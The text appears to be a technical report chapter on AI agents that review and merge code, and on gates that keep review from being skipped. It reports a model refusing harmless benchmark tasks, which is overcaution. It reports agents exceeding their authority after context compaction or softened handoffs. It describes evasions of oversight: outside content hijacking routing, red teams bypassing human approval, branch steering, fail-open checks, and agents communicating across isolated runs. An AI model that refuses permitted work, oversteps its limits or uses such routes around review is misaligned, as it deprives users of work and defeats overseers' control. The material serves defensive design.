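Software companies have begun to let AI approve some code without a human reviewer. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) describes one code repository at the web company Vercel, where an agent reviews and merges most pull requests (proposed changes) on its own. The average time to merge fell from 29 hours to 10.9 hours. *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests* (Smith, 2026) reports that GitHub's assistant Copilot can now approve pull requests as well as comment on them.

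The most detailed account comes from Meta. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, report that the number of changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, mostly because of AI agents, while the share that got a review within 24 hours fell. Meta's answer is RADAR, a system that approves and merges changes it considers low-risk and sends the rest to people. A machine-learning model ranks changes by how likely they are to cause trouble, and the conditions for approval depend on who or what wrote the change:

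| Source of the change | Risk ranking required | AI review of each change | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script that always makes the same kind of edit | None | No | Approval of the script itself |
| Script that uses a language model | Below a set threshold | Yes | Approval of the script's configuration |
| AI agent following a standard prompt | Safest 20%, or 50% for prompts on an approved list | Yes | Clean record over 60 days; daily limit |
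| Human | Safest 5% by default | Yes | Eligible role; team with an on-call rota |

A standard prompt has a clean record if its changes caused no production incidents in the past 60 days and people rarely rejected or reverted them. The AI reviewer must be at least 8 out of 10 confident and find no sign of risk, such as a logic error or a security hole. Approved changes from bots then wait for a set period while a person can still reject them.

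RADAR excludes open-source code, code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (the US law on financial reporting), and anything that needs an additional review. It also blocks prompts that have caused incidents, and changes written by people that touch certain files or that a reviewer has already rejected. Parts of the company can adjust the risk threshold, and one has set it so loosely for bots that that part relies on the AI reviewer alone.

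Changes that the AI reviewer passes can satisfy the gate property if Meta treats the reviewer as authorised. Changes made by the fixed scripts can't, because Meta approves each script once and nobody checks each result.

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them by the time of the paper. Developers reverted the changes it reviewed a third as often as other changes, and production incidents were a fiftieth as common. The median time in review was 35% shorter than with human reviewers.

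The low incident rate doesn't show that RADAR's review is as good as a person's, because RADAR selects the changes least likely to cause incidents. Adams and colleagues give the example of a risk model that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Even before any review, incidents would then be 13.5 times as common among the flagged changes as among the rest. The comparison also covers every change that RADAR reviewed, including about 200,000 that it did not merge itself. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign changes at random and that other differences may explain the results.

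PyTorch, an open-source machine-learning project that began at Meta, now uses a similar system called GreenLight, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026). In its plans for AI coding, PyTorch (2026) limited automatic approval to maintainers who could already approve changes to the files concerned, because the method depends on trusting the author. It said it aimed to speed up easy reviews without lowering the project's standards.

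### How a skip rule can fail

A skip rule estimates risk from past changes, so it can fail when future changes are different, for example because people and agents respond to the rule. Suppose the shop stops reviewing help-page changes of under 20 lines because they have almost never contained defects. That record comes from changes whose authors had no reason to make them look harmless. An outsider who can influence the coder could now have it put something dangerous in a short help-page edit, and p for such edits would no longer be 0.5%. Even without an attacker, a coder under pressure to finish could learn that small changes merge faster and split a risky change into several pieces.

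Rare but very large losses cause a different problem, because the shop's past data may not include any. Suppose that 999 defects in 1,000 cost the shop $500 each and the other one exposes customers' payment details and costs $2 million. The average loss per defect is then about $2,500. With p = 0.5%, d = 80% and c = $5, a review prevents an expected loss of $10, so the shop should review. But 10,000 past changes would contain only about 50 defects, with a 95% chance that none was the expensive kind. In that case, the shop would estimate L at $500 and skip the review under the break-even rule.

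Similarly, a clean record is weak evidence of a low incident rate unless it covers many changes. A standard prompt would need about 240 changes in a row without an incident before the shop could be 95% confident that the prompt's incident rate is below 1.25%.

### Exclusions, audits and control of the rule

Hard exclusions are the best protection against rare large losses, because they don't depend on estimating p. The shop can require a review for every change to payments, logins or customer data, however safe the change appears. To identify these changes, it should have a program list the files each change touches, rather than rely on a label or description written by the coder. But exclusions protect only against dangers that somebody thought of, and a harmless-looking file can affect an important one.

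Random audits can reveal unexpected problems. The shop reviews a random sample of the changes that the rule would let through, which supplies the same kind of missing data as Xu and colleagues' experiments. With c = $5 and L = $500, a review is worthwhile if it finds a defect in more than 1% of changes. Ruling out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes 300 audits that find nothing. At an audit rate of 5%, that requires 6,000 changes and costs $1,500. If the true values are p = 0.5% and L = $500, skipping the other 5,700 reviews saves about $17,000 after allowing for the extra defects.

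Audits are much less useful against a single attack. With a 5% audit rate and a reviewer that catches 80% of defects, the chance of stopping one bad change is 4%. If an attacker submits 20 bad changes, the chance of catching at least one is 56%. The audits also have to be unpredictable, because if the coder can tell which changes will be audited, the sample no longer represents the rest.

Every change to the skip rule needs review. Meta once raised a RADAR threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and one such edit can remove human review from thousands of later changes. In the shop, the file that contains the rule should be on the list of hard exclusions. Otherwise the coder could widen the rule through a small change that skips review under the existing rule.

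A learned risk model can switch off a review but is too complex to test completely, so it doesn't meet Anderson's requirements for a gate. RADAR and the method of Xu and colleagues limit this problem by also requiring fixed conditions, at least for some kinds of work, so a mistaken prediction can't override an exclusion or a failed test. But a mistaken prediction can still let a bad change skip the review it needed if the change meets those conditions.

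## Outside content that changes the route

When the orchestrator is a language model, it may also skip a stage because of something it has read. It usually chooses the next stage by reading what the earlier stages produced, and some of that text comes from outside sources. A web page, a file or another agent's report can then affect the control flow, meaning which steps run and in what order. In ordinary software, data affects the control flow only where the programmer has written a test for it, such as "if the postcode is empty, show an error".

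Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* that a language model processes trusted instructions and untrusted data as a single stream of text. Builders can mark the untrusted parts, and developers can train models to ignore instructions inside them, but persistent attackers have kept getting past both defenses. Processor designers solved a similar problem by letting the operating system mark each region of memory as writable or executable, but not both. Nobody has yet built a reliable equivalent for the text that models read.

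### From a web page to the releaser

Suppose the shop's coder reads a delivery company's online documentation to learn how to use its address-checking service. The shop doesn't control that page. The coder then writes a handoff that partly paraphrases the page, and the orchestrator trusts the handoff because it comes from the shop's own coder. The orchestrator chooses the next stage and instructs the releaser, which trusts the orchestrator. The text gains trust at each step. The delivery company has no authority to choose the shop's next stage, but its page may have influenced the choice, and the releaser can't tell whether it did.

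Some outside influence is necessary. The documentation should determine how the coder formats a postcode, but it should not affect whether the reviewer runs. When the orchestrator is a model, both kinds of influence reach it through the same text.

*Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control-Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) is among the papers showing that outside content can redirect multi-agent systems in this way. This can also happen without an attacker, for example if an outdated note in a file misleads the orchestrator. In either case, a merge tool that enforces the gate property would reject a version that had skipped review.

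### Microsoft's remedies

Microsoft has a red team that attacks AI systems with permission, to find their weaknesses. It published a list of agent failures in April 2025 and extended it in 2026 after a year of tests on deployed systems. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* adds seven categories, and three of them concern the route that work takes:

- **Goal hijacking:** instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's final aim.
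- **Inter-agent trust escalation:** an agent claims an identity or a permission that it doesn't have, and the orchestrator doesn't check.
- **Session context contamination:** material from early in a long session biases later decisions, although no single step looks wrong.

The red team bypassed human approval more consistently than any other control. Microsoft calls the frequency "very high" but gives no rates. Tests by skilled attackers also don't show how often approval fails in everyday use. Three of Microsoft's remedies apply directly to a review stage.

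One option is to have fixed rules trigger the approval. In separate guidance, Microsoft calls letting the model decide when a person must review "the critical design mistake", because a misleading or ambiguous instruction can then lead the model to skip the review. It recommends having the application or the orchestrator enforce the requirement. For the shop, this helps only if the orchestrator is a program or the merge tool applies the rule itself.

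Another remedy is to verify each agent's identity. The builder gives every agent a credential at set-up, every message carries proof of its sender, such as a signature, and the orchestrator ignores any role that an agent claims in its text. The planner's "reviewed and approved" would then no longer pass for the reviewer's verdict. In a test with six agents, *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) found that signing messages cut the success rate of attacks between agents from 31% to 2.8%. But Christodorescu and colleagues warn that knowing where a message came from doesn't make it safe or correct. The coder can still sign a report that contains text from the delivery company's page.

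Microsoft also recommends building approval prompts from the actual tool calls. If an agent asks the shop's manager to "release the address update", the manager approves the agent's description of the action. A program can instead read the pending call and show that it would merge version 2, which changes 14 files, two of them on the payment page. Microsoft advises splitting combined actions into their parts before asking, setting stricter requirements for actions that are hard to undo, and monitoring how often agents ask, since people who get too many requests stop reading them. It has published no measurements of how much these changes help.

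### Asking another model whether a step fits the goal

Some builders add a second model that checks each step against the user's original request. Jha and colleagues describe such defences, including LlamaFirewall, which test whether each call to an agent is "related to" the objective and "likely to further" it. The researchers bypassed these checks even when advanced models performed them. They blame vague definitions of what fits the goal, the checker's incomplete view of what has happened, and a basic conflict between safety and usefulness.

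All three problems appear in the shop. The manager asked for a feature that lets customers correct an address, and calling the releaser is related to that goal and furthers it. The call is wrong only because the review is missing, and a checker that judges steps one at a time may not detect a missing step. Even if the builder configures it to look for a review, it may find a passing verdict and miss that the coder edited the files afterward.

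A stricter checker would also block useful work. For example, the coder might discover that the address form shares code with the invoices, so the invoice code has to change too. Nobody mentioned invoices in the request, and a checker that has only the request can't easily distinguish this step from a harmful detour. If the builder loosens the check to allow such steps, harmful ones will also get through more easily.

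The second model also has no exact specification of what it should allow, so nobody can prove that it enforces the right rule. Christodorescu and colleagues call such models "unpredictably probabilistic" monitors, and outside content can mislead them too. The second model may still catch some attacks that would otherwise succeed, but it can't replace the gate.

### Fixing the plan before reading

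A more dependable approach is to decide on the steps before any agent reads outside content. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

In the plan-then-execute design, the model commits to a fixed list of tool calls after reading only the user's request. For example, an assistant asked to send today's schedule to the user's boss plans to read the calendar and then email the boss's address. Text in the calendar can't add a third step or change the recipient, but it can change what the email says.

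For the shop, the plan would be to call the coder, the reviewer and the releaser in that order, and the orchestrator would settle it before the coder opened the documentation. The plan also needs branches, because a failed review should send the work back to the coder. In a more flexible design, code-then-execute, the model writes a short program instead of a list:

```
version = coder(request)
verdict = reviewer(version)
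if verdict == "pass":
    releaser(version)
```

If the model leaves the reviewer out when it writes the plan, a pipeline that is held to that plan will skip the review every time. Ordinary code therefore has to reject any plan with a path to the releaser that bypasses the reviewer. It can do this before anything runs.

### Keeping outside text away from the planner

Long tasks often require new decisions partway through, so the planning model may have to handle results that contain outside text. The "dual LLM" design, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, divides the work between two models. A privileged model plans and can call tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. The quarantined model stores its results in named variables, which the privileged model can pass on without seeing their contents.

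CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines this division with code-then-execute. The privileged model writes a program, and the interpreter that runs it tracks where every value came from. Before each tool call, the interpreter can apply a security policy, such as a ban on emailing private data to someone who isn't allowed to read it. Outside data can determine which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new one.

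The verdict has to affect what happens next, and the reviewer may have read code that contains outside text, so a review pipeline can't fully exclude outside influence from routing. The builder can limit that influence by accepting only a few fixed values as verdicts. If the reviewer can return only "pass" or "fail", its comments can't affect where the orchestrator sends the work. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend similar restrictions on the output of quarantined models.

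Their safest design for a coding agent also restricts the agent's input. A quarantined model converts outside documentation into a strictly formatted description, where function names, for example, can have at most 30 characters. The coding agent therefore never reads the explanations and examples that programmers usually rely on.

#### Several protected agents can be unsafe together

CaMeL was designed for a single agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that protecting every agent separately doesn't protect the whole system. An orchestrator can correctly treat a web page as untrusted data and then paste part of it into a message to another agent. The second agent treats the orchestrator as its user, so it reads the message as trusted instructions and bases its plan on them.

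They also prove that this weakness exists in any hierarchy of two or more agents where some agent A has a tool that returns untrusted data and users can ask agents to use one tool's result in a call to another. If A has an agent B below it, some request will make A use the tool and put the result in its message to B. If A is the lower agent, some request will make the agent above it get the result from A and include it in a second message to A. In both cases, untrusted data affects an agent's plan. The proof shows only that at least one such request exists, so a pipeline that allows only a few fixed requests may still be safe.

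Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits every message between agents into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, so outside text can be passed only in the variables, which the receiving agent's planner can't read.

#### Protection and lost usefulness

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested both versions on 97 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, which they divided among teams of agents. They ran 949 attacks against each of five models in each configuration. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. They measured task completion separately, without attacks.

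| Model | Attacks that succeeded: no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL | Tasks completed: no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
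| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Two older models got most of CaMeL's measured benefit, but they also completed about two-thirds fewer tasks with it. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in this test without CaMeL, so adding it brought no measured security benefit and lowered task completion by about 21 percentage points. GPT-5.5 could still be vulnerable, because the test used a fixed set of attacks and a determined attacker would adapt to the model. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attackers succeeded against every leading model tested.

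Claude Fable 5's completion rates are low partly because it often refused harmless tasks. On the 45 tasks without refusals, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with multi-CaMeL. In a second benchmark, on industrial maintenance, multi-CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's completion rate from 87.5% to 79.5% and Fable 5's from 88.4% to 67.9%.

Most of the lost tasks failed because the model had to write its program before seeing any results. Sometimes a result showed that the task needed another step that the program had no branch for. In other cases, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for different ones, and the program continued anyway.

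Such losses are easy to miss if a benchmark's tasks never depend on what the agent finds. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of tasks that do depend on it, such as following a configuration file, and tests eight defences. None was trustworthy, useful and fast at once. Some of those that restrict an agent's actions tripled the cost, and others refused so early that the agent was useless for complex tasks. Many defences had looked good on older benchmarks because they suppress outside content, and suppressing it does little harm when the user's request already contains everything the agent needs.

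The shop can probably avoid much of this loss by fixing only the order of its stages. It knows in advance that a review comes between coding and release, and Lwin and Kumar's COBOL experiment suggests that letting a program control a known order sacrifices little accuracy. Within its own stage, the coder can still read documentation and change its approach, as long as it has no tool that can merge.

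### Restricting calls to a permitted graph

If the orchestrator has to remain a model, a program can still limit which agent may call which. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes one such defence, ControlValve, built by Jha and colleagues. Before the task starts, a language model that has seen only trusted information draws up a graph of permitted calls and writes rules in plain language for each one. During the task, ordinary code checks every call against the graph. If the graph permits the call, a second model judges whether it also follows the rules.

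The shop's graph would let work pass from planner to coder to reviewer, and then either back to the coder or on to the releaser. It would have no connection from coder to releaser, so the program would block that call however persuasive the coder's report was. An unexpected request to change the invoice code would still be possible, because the graph restricts only the route the work takes, not its content.

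The main weakness is that the model may draw a graph that permits too much, and any unnecessary connection stays open for the whole task. A pipeline with known stages doesn't need a model to draw the graph, because a person can draw it once and put it under review like any other code. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026) notes that if a model draws the graph after reading manipulated content, the graph will reflect the manipulation. The system in that paper therefore builds its graph of authorised steps separately, from clean information, and compares it with what the agent did.

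In the six-agent test, *Beyond Single-Model Injection* found that a graph of permitted message flows caught 84% of attacks that spread from agent to agent. Such a graph can miss an attack when the harmful message travels along a permitted connection.

### What remains exposed on a permitted route

A graph that shows only which agents may call which others allows the reviewer to hand work to the releaser even after a fail verdict. ControlValve leaves conditions such as "only after a pass" to the model that judges whether the rules are followed. For a review stage, ordinary code can check the verdict instead.

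Outside data can also make a pipeline take a harmful branch that its plan already contains. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering. For example, a rule that exempts help-page edits from review creates such a branch. The surest protection is to require a review on every branch that ends in a release.

Where branches have to differ, the builder can set fixed limits for each one in advance. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) applies this idea to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Its system, COBRA, checks the agents' outgoing requests and tool calls against the limits for the current branch. It blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks (98%) in four benchmarks.

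An agent can make a permitted call at the right stage but with the wrong arguments. For example, if the releaser takes the version number from the coder's handoff, and outside text has affected that handoff, the releaser may merge a version that the reviewer never approved. The merge tool can prevent this by refusing any version that doesn't match the one in the reviewer's verdict.

Tracking where data came from is itself imperfect. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's interpreter can label a value as trusted even when that value depends on an untrusted condition, and multi-CaMeL inherits this flaw. More cautious labels stop being useful after a few steps. When a model combines several inputs, the only safe assumption is that its output depends on all of them, so nearly everything soon counts as untrusted.

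Finally, a graph of calls covers only the connections the builder knows about. Christodorescu and colleagues discuss an incident at OpenAI in which agents in separate, isolated test runs communicated through a shared service for downloading software packages. The shop's agents could affect one another through a shared log or settings file without making a forbidden call, so the builder also has to restrict who can write to those files.

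## Verdicts that are missing or lose their force

A fixed route guarantees only that work passes through the reviewer before release. The reviewer may still return nothing usable, or a clear objection may weaken to a mild remark before it reaches the releaser. A log of stages would look normal in both cases.

### Four ways to end up without a verdict

| What went wrong | Failing open | Failing closed |
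|---|---|---|
| The reviewer doesn't answer in time | The releaser merges when the time limit runs out | The version waits while the orchestrator tries again or alerts the manager |
| The reply is empty or unreadable | Anything but a clear "fail" counts as a pass | Only an exact "pass" counts |
| A condition skipped the review | "Skipped" counts as success | Only a pass from a review that ran counts |
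| The retries run out | The last version goes out | The job ends with a recorded reason, and nothing merges |

By default, two popular coding agents, Claude Code and Cursor, let an action go ahead when a check on it times out. Both let builders attach hooks, which are scripts that run at set points (for example, just before the agent runs a command) and can block what comes next. According to Anthropic, Claude Code lets the action go ahead on most events if the hook crashes, times out or prints invalid output. Cursor's *Hooks* documentation gives the same default. Each product has a setting that makes a failed hook block the action instead.

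Claude Code's setting has no effect on hooks that run when the agent finishes a task, which is a natural place to put a review. A block at that point sends the agent back to work, and the agent can't repair a hook that won't run. The shop would do better to attach its check to the merge command. By default, the check's script also has to end with code 2 to block the merge, because Claude Code doesn't block on code 1, the usual sign of failure on Unix systems.

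A program that checks only for a rejection treats an unreadable reply as approval. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent systems call a language model. One of the systems, the research agent STORM, asks a model whether a user's topic is appropriate and requests the answer "Yes." or "No." The program rejects the topic only if the reply starts with "No", so a lowercase "no" or a refusal to answer counts as approval. The same function does reject the topic if the call itself causes an error.

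A gate that fails closed doesn't help if an earlier component has already turned the failure into a pass. Google's coding agent Gemini CLI has an optional policy check, in which a model decides whether to allow a tool call, deny it or ask the user. The code returns "allow" if the model's reply is empty or unreadable, or if the request fails. Two later guards would block the call if the check reported an error, but they receive an ordinary "allow" instead. The forum thread *Hooks not firing. Cannot have guardrails* describes a similar problem in Cursor. On Windows, an invisible character at the start of the input stopped a user's script from reading it, and the script's error handler answered "allow". A script at Bashi AI, described in the next section, recorded failed checks as passing.

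Weng and colleagues found 146 cases of fail-open handling in 30 of the 40 systems. In 23 cases, a bad reply could have caused harm, but rejecting invalid replies would have narrowed an attack in only one case and stopped it in none. Fail-open handling in these systems seems dangerous mainly when something breaks by accident.

Retries can run out because the reviewer keeps returning nothing, or because the coder and the reviewer go back and forth without reaching a pass. Retries need a limit, and the builder has to decide what happens when the pipeline reaches it. Cursor, for example, has a default limit of five loops for hooks that run when an agent stops. *VReAct* (2026) contrasts agents that stop only because they hit a cap on steps with agents that halt for a recorded cause, and argues that a component has to halt with a stated reason to be usable in a larger system. For the shop, "five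 rounds, no pass" should be a separate result that the releaser treats like a fail.

The orchestrator should repeat a review of the same version only if the earlier review returned no verdict. Suppose the reviewer wrongly passes a certain bad version one time in ten, independently each time. If the orchestrator also repeats reviews that return a fail, the version has a 41% chance of passing within five attempts.

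### Checks that GitHub counts as successful

GitHub lets a project name required checks that must succeed before a merge. GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks* lists success, skipped and neutral as successful results. A timeout is not on the list, so a check that times out blocks the merge, but a skipped check lets it proceed. An AI reviewer that reports "neutral" when it has no opinion also satisfies the requirement.

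A GitHub workflow is a file that describes one or more jobs, and skipping the whole workflow has a different effect from skipping a single job. If a filter skips the whole workflow, for example because the change touches none of the listed folders, its checks stay pending and block the merge. If the workflow runs but a condition skips one job, that job reports "Success" and, according to GitHub's *Status checks*, won't prevent a merge even if it is a required check.

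A skipped review can let through a change that has failed its tests. Suppose a repository has a job called "tests" and another called "review", which runs only if "tests" succeeds, and the owner has made only "review" a required check. When the tests fail, GitHub skips the review, and the change can then be merged. GitHub's remedy is a setting that runs the review job whether or not the tests succeed. The review job must then include a check that the tests passed.

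Other services handle the same results differently. The hosting company Render used to deploy new code automatically only if every check reported success. *"Neutral" and "Skipped" GitHub checks no longer block auto-deploys* (2025) announced that Render would accept those two results as well. *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration* explains that CircleCI, which runs tests for other companies, dropped a plan to report skipped jobs to GitHub as successes, partly to prevent people from bypassing required checks. In a pipeline that uses several such services, a "skipped" can become a "success" at any connection between them, so a builder has to test the whole chain.

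### What failing closed costs

A gate that fails closed stops legitimate work whenever the reviewer breaks. In July 2026, a fault inside Cursor prevented hooks from starting. A user who had set a hook to fail closed reported in *Agent Shell hard-locks* that the agent could no longer run any shell commands, sometimes until he reloaded the window. One log contained 163 of these errors. He kept the setting on, and Cursor's staff agreed with that decision. They later fixed the fault, but Cursor still blocks the action when it can't start a hook that is set to fail closed.

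Somebody noticed this fault and complained, as Saltzer and Schroeder would have predicted. Cursor has also failed open. Another thread, *beforeShellExecution hook*, describes a script that was meant to block a command but returned a malformed reply, and Cursor ran the command. A staff member called failing open "the wrong default" for security hooks.

Some vendors defend failing open. Cisco's *Fail modes*, in its DefenseClaw documentation, recommends letting agents continue when the checking service is unreachable, arguing that disabling a developer's tools over a restart is worse than a brief gap in monitoring. That is reasonable for a service that watches every small action, but the argument is weaker at the release step, where a bad merge can do much more harm than a short delay usually would. Failing open also lets anyone who can overload the reviewer bypass it. GitLab blocks by default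 but offers a fail-open setting, which its *Toggle merge request approval policies to fail open or fail closed* presents as a way to introduce checks gradually in projects that don't yet run them all.

Retries make missing verdicts much rarer. If 2% of calls to the reviewer return nothing and the failures are independent, three attempts leave 8 changes in a million without a verdict. An outage makes all three attempts fail, so the shop also needs a person authorised to review urgent fixes. That person's verdict satisfies the gate property, which switching the gate off would violate.

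### Averages that hide a missing reviewer

Suppose the shop has three reviewers, for correctness, design and security. Each scores a change from 0 to 10, and the releaser merges if the average is at least 7. The correctness reviewer gives 9, the design reviewer gives 8, and the security reviewer times out. If the program averages the scores it has, the result is (9 + 8) / 2 = 8.5, and the change merges without a security review, even though a security score below 4 would have blocked it.

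Counting the missing score as zero gives 17 / 3, or about 5.7, which blocks the change. With three reviewers and a threshold of 7, one zero always blocks, because the other two would need to average 10.5. But with four reviewers the other three need to average only about 9.3, and with five the other four need 8.75, so a missing score can go unnoticed more easily as reviewers are added. The security reviewer is also probably more likely to time out on large, complicated changes, which most need its review.

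A safer rule is to list the required reviewers by name and merge only if each has returned a passing verdict. This also prevents high design scores from outweighing a serious security objection.

Even this rule can fail if the program applies it wrongly. GitLab's *Merge request approval policies* requires extra approval unless every security scanner named in a policy has produced a report. GitLab's *Security gap*, a bug report for version 19.0.1, describes a case where GitLab didn't enforce this. When the scanner that checks a project's outside packages was the only one and it crashed, GitLab blocked the merge as intended. When it crashed but other scanners succeeded, GitLab showed the change as "Ready to merge", although the policy was set to fail closed. The bug report suggests that GitLab checked whether any scanner had produced a report, not whether all of them had. Moving the crashed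 scanner to its own rule made no difference.

A builder who tested this policy with only one scanner would have concluded that it worked. The shop should therefore test its gate with all the reviewers running, removing each verdict in turn. It should also check that the list of reviewers is complete. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of damage caused by agents, reports that a mistyped server name in its own settings could have silently dropped a verifier and turned a fail into a pass. None of its 76 verifiers had this fault, and the program now tests for it.

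### Verdicts that survive only in words

A verdict can also lose its force after it arrives. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives an example with a single agent. A user asks for suggestions on which emails to delete and adds, "Don't act until I tell you to." The agent complies at first. When the conversation gets long, the software compacts it by replacing the earlier part with a summary. The summary describes the task as deleting promotional emails and spam but omits the instruction to wait. When the user asks the agent to continue, it deletes ten emails.

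Compaction seems to be dangerous only when it drops the limits on an agent's authority. In an experiment in *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents broke those limits in 87% of runs where the summary omitted them, and in none where the summary kept them or the agents had the full conversation.

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a subtler loss, in which later agents can still see the problem but no longer treat it as a reason to stop. In the paper's main example, a reviewer finds that a document for a vendor lacks a required security approval. The handoff mentions the missing approval but describes it as a formality for later. The next agent acknowledges the gap and asks to send the document anyway.

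The study calls such an unmet condition a blocker and records it in four parts:

- **Stop status:** the action is forbidden for now.
- **Prerequisite:** what has to happen first, such as a security approval.
- **Owner:** who has the authority to settle it.
- **Fallback:** what the agent may do in the meantime, such as request the approval.

Each of the 1,296 episodes had three steps. A model with the full policy identified the blocker, and the researchers kept only episodes where it was correct. A model then wrote a particular kind of handoff. Finally, an executor that could read the handoff but not the policy chose an action. The tasks included exporting customer data, sharing restricted documents and changing audit logs. Sun and colleagues counted a blocker as deactivated if the handoff softened, postponed or omitted it, or left out a part that the executor needed.

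| Handoff | What it did with the blocker | Episodes | Blockers deactivated | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct record | Passed it on in full | 336 | 0% | 0% |
| Ownership deferral | Left the approval for the next agent to settle | 120 | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Low-risk framing | Repeated that the risk was low | 72 | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Multihop compression | Summarised it over several simulated steps | 72 | 97.2% | 31.9% |
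| Plan assimilation | Treated it as a change to an existing plan | 72 | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Precedent substitution | Cited a similar earlier case | 120 | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Compression with fixed fields | Shortened it but kept its structure | 72 | 27.8% | 0% |

The remaining 432 episodes used four other kinds of handoff. These deactivated 34% to 50% of blockers and led to forbidden actions in 1% to 31% of episodes.

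Multihop compression damaged nearly every record but led to about half as many forbidden actions as ownership deferral. Sun and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on the executor's rules as well as on the handoff. The difference may arise because the executor holds back when a summary is vague but proceeds when the handoff makes approval its own responsibility. Whether or not that explanation is right, counting only forbidden actions would miss much of the damage to the records.

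#### Repairing the record or warning the executor

The researchers then ran each of 64 handoffs, nearly all damaged, through two executor set-ups. Without repair, the executors recognised the blocker in 6.2% of runs and chose a forbidden action in 85.2%. With all four parts restored, they recognised the blocker in 99.2% of runs and never chose a forbidden action.

The stop status mattered most. In a separate test with newly written handoffs, 81.2% of runs without a repair ended in a forbidden action. Adding only the stop status reduced this to zero, compared with 10.9% for the fallback alone, 21.9% for the owner alone, and 73.4% for the prerequisite alone. Telling an executor that an approval is missing apparently does not always make it wait.

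Warning the executor also reduced forbidden actions. On the original 64 handoffs, a prompt to check for visible authorisation cut them from 85.2% to 1.6%, and a stricter prompt cut them to zero. But the warnings didn't change the handoffs, and 95.3% of their blockers remained deactivated. Another agent that later used the same handoff without the warning would have the same problem. In the shop, this might happen when the coder reads old review notes before starting the next feature.

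#### How far the results apply

These percentages don't show how often real pipelines lose a verdict. The tasks were synthetic, with a short list of possible actions, and the researchers designed most of the handoffs to put pressure on the blocker. In the multihop episodes, one model wrote the whole sequence of summaries in a single response. The executor also had instructions to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to stop for mere caveats, so a blocker that had become a caveat was unlikely to stop it.

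Models also differed widely. Across all kinds of handoff, GPT-5.4-mini never chose a forbidden action, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 43% or 58% of episodes, depending on whether it reasoned before answering. In a small test with two real agent frameworks, ownership deferral led to forbidden actions in 6 of 8 episodes with AutoGen and 5 of 8 with LangGraph.

The comparison between kinds of handoff is more informative than the absolute rates. The reviewer found the problem every time, and the direct record always included it. The problem was lost when the verdict was rewritten, so a better reviewer would not have helped. A pipeline can avoid this loss by passing verdicts on unchanged.

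### What the release step should read

A verdict that a program can act on needs fixed fields. If the shop's security reviewer wants the address form to have a test of its own, its verdict might look like this:

```
review:        security
reviewer:      security-agent
version:       2
result:        blocked
prerequisite:  address form has its own passing test
owner:         security-agent
fallback:      return to coder
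basis:         code changes, test results
issued:        10:10
expires:       18:10
```

The result must be one of a few permitted values, and the merge tool accepts only "pass". A conditional pass is therefore recorded as "blocked" until the owner confirms that the condition holds and issues a new verdict. The orchestrator and the coder use the prerequisite, owner and fallback to decide what to do next, but the merge tool doesn't need to interpret them.

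The basis lists what the reviewer relied on. In an example from *RAILS* (2026), a proposal for settling payments between agents, six verifiers check a coding agent's work. One, a language model, accepts the agent's own report and returns a pass with a confidence of 0.78. Because its verdict lists that report as part of the basis, the system can give the verdict less weight than one based only on the code. Another verifier, which relied on the code changes, correctly returns a fail.

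Verdicts need an expiry time because a correct verdict can become wrong. *Approved Too Late* (2026) studied language models that approve actions in systems that continually adjust themselves. When the same action was judged again eight simulator steps later, the verdict changed in 5.3% to 48.4% of cases, depending on the system. Code changes more slowly, but merging someone else's work can make an approved version unsafe. The shop could cancel open verdicts after each merge instead of after a set time.

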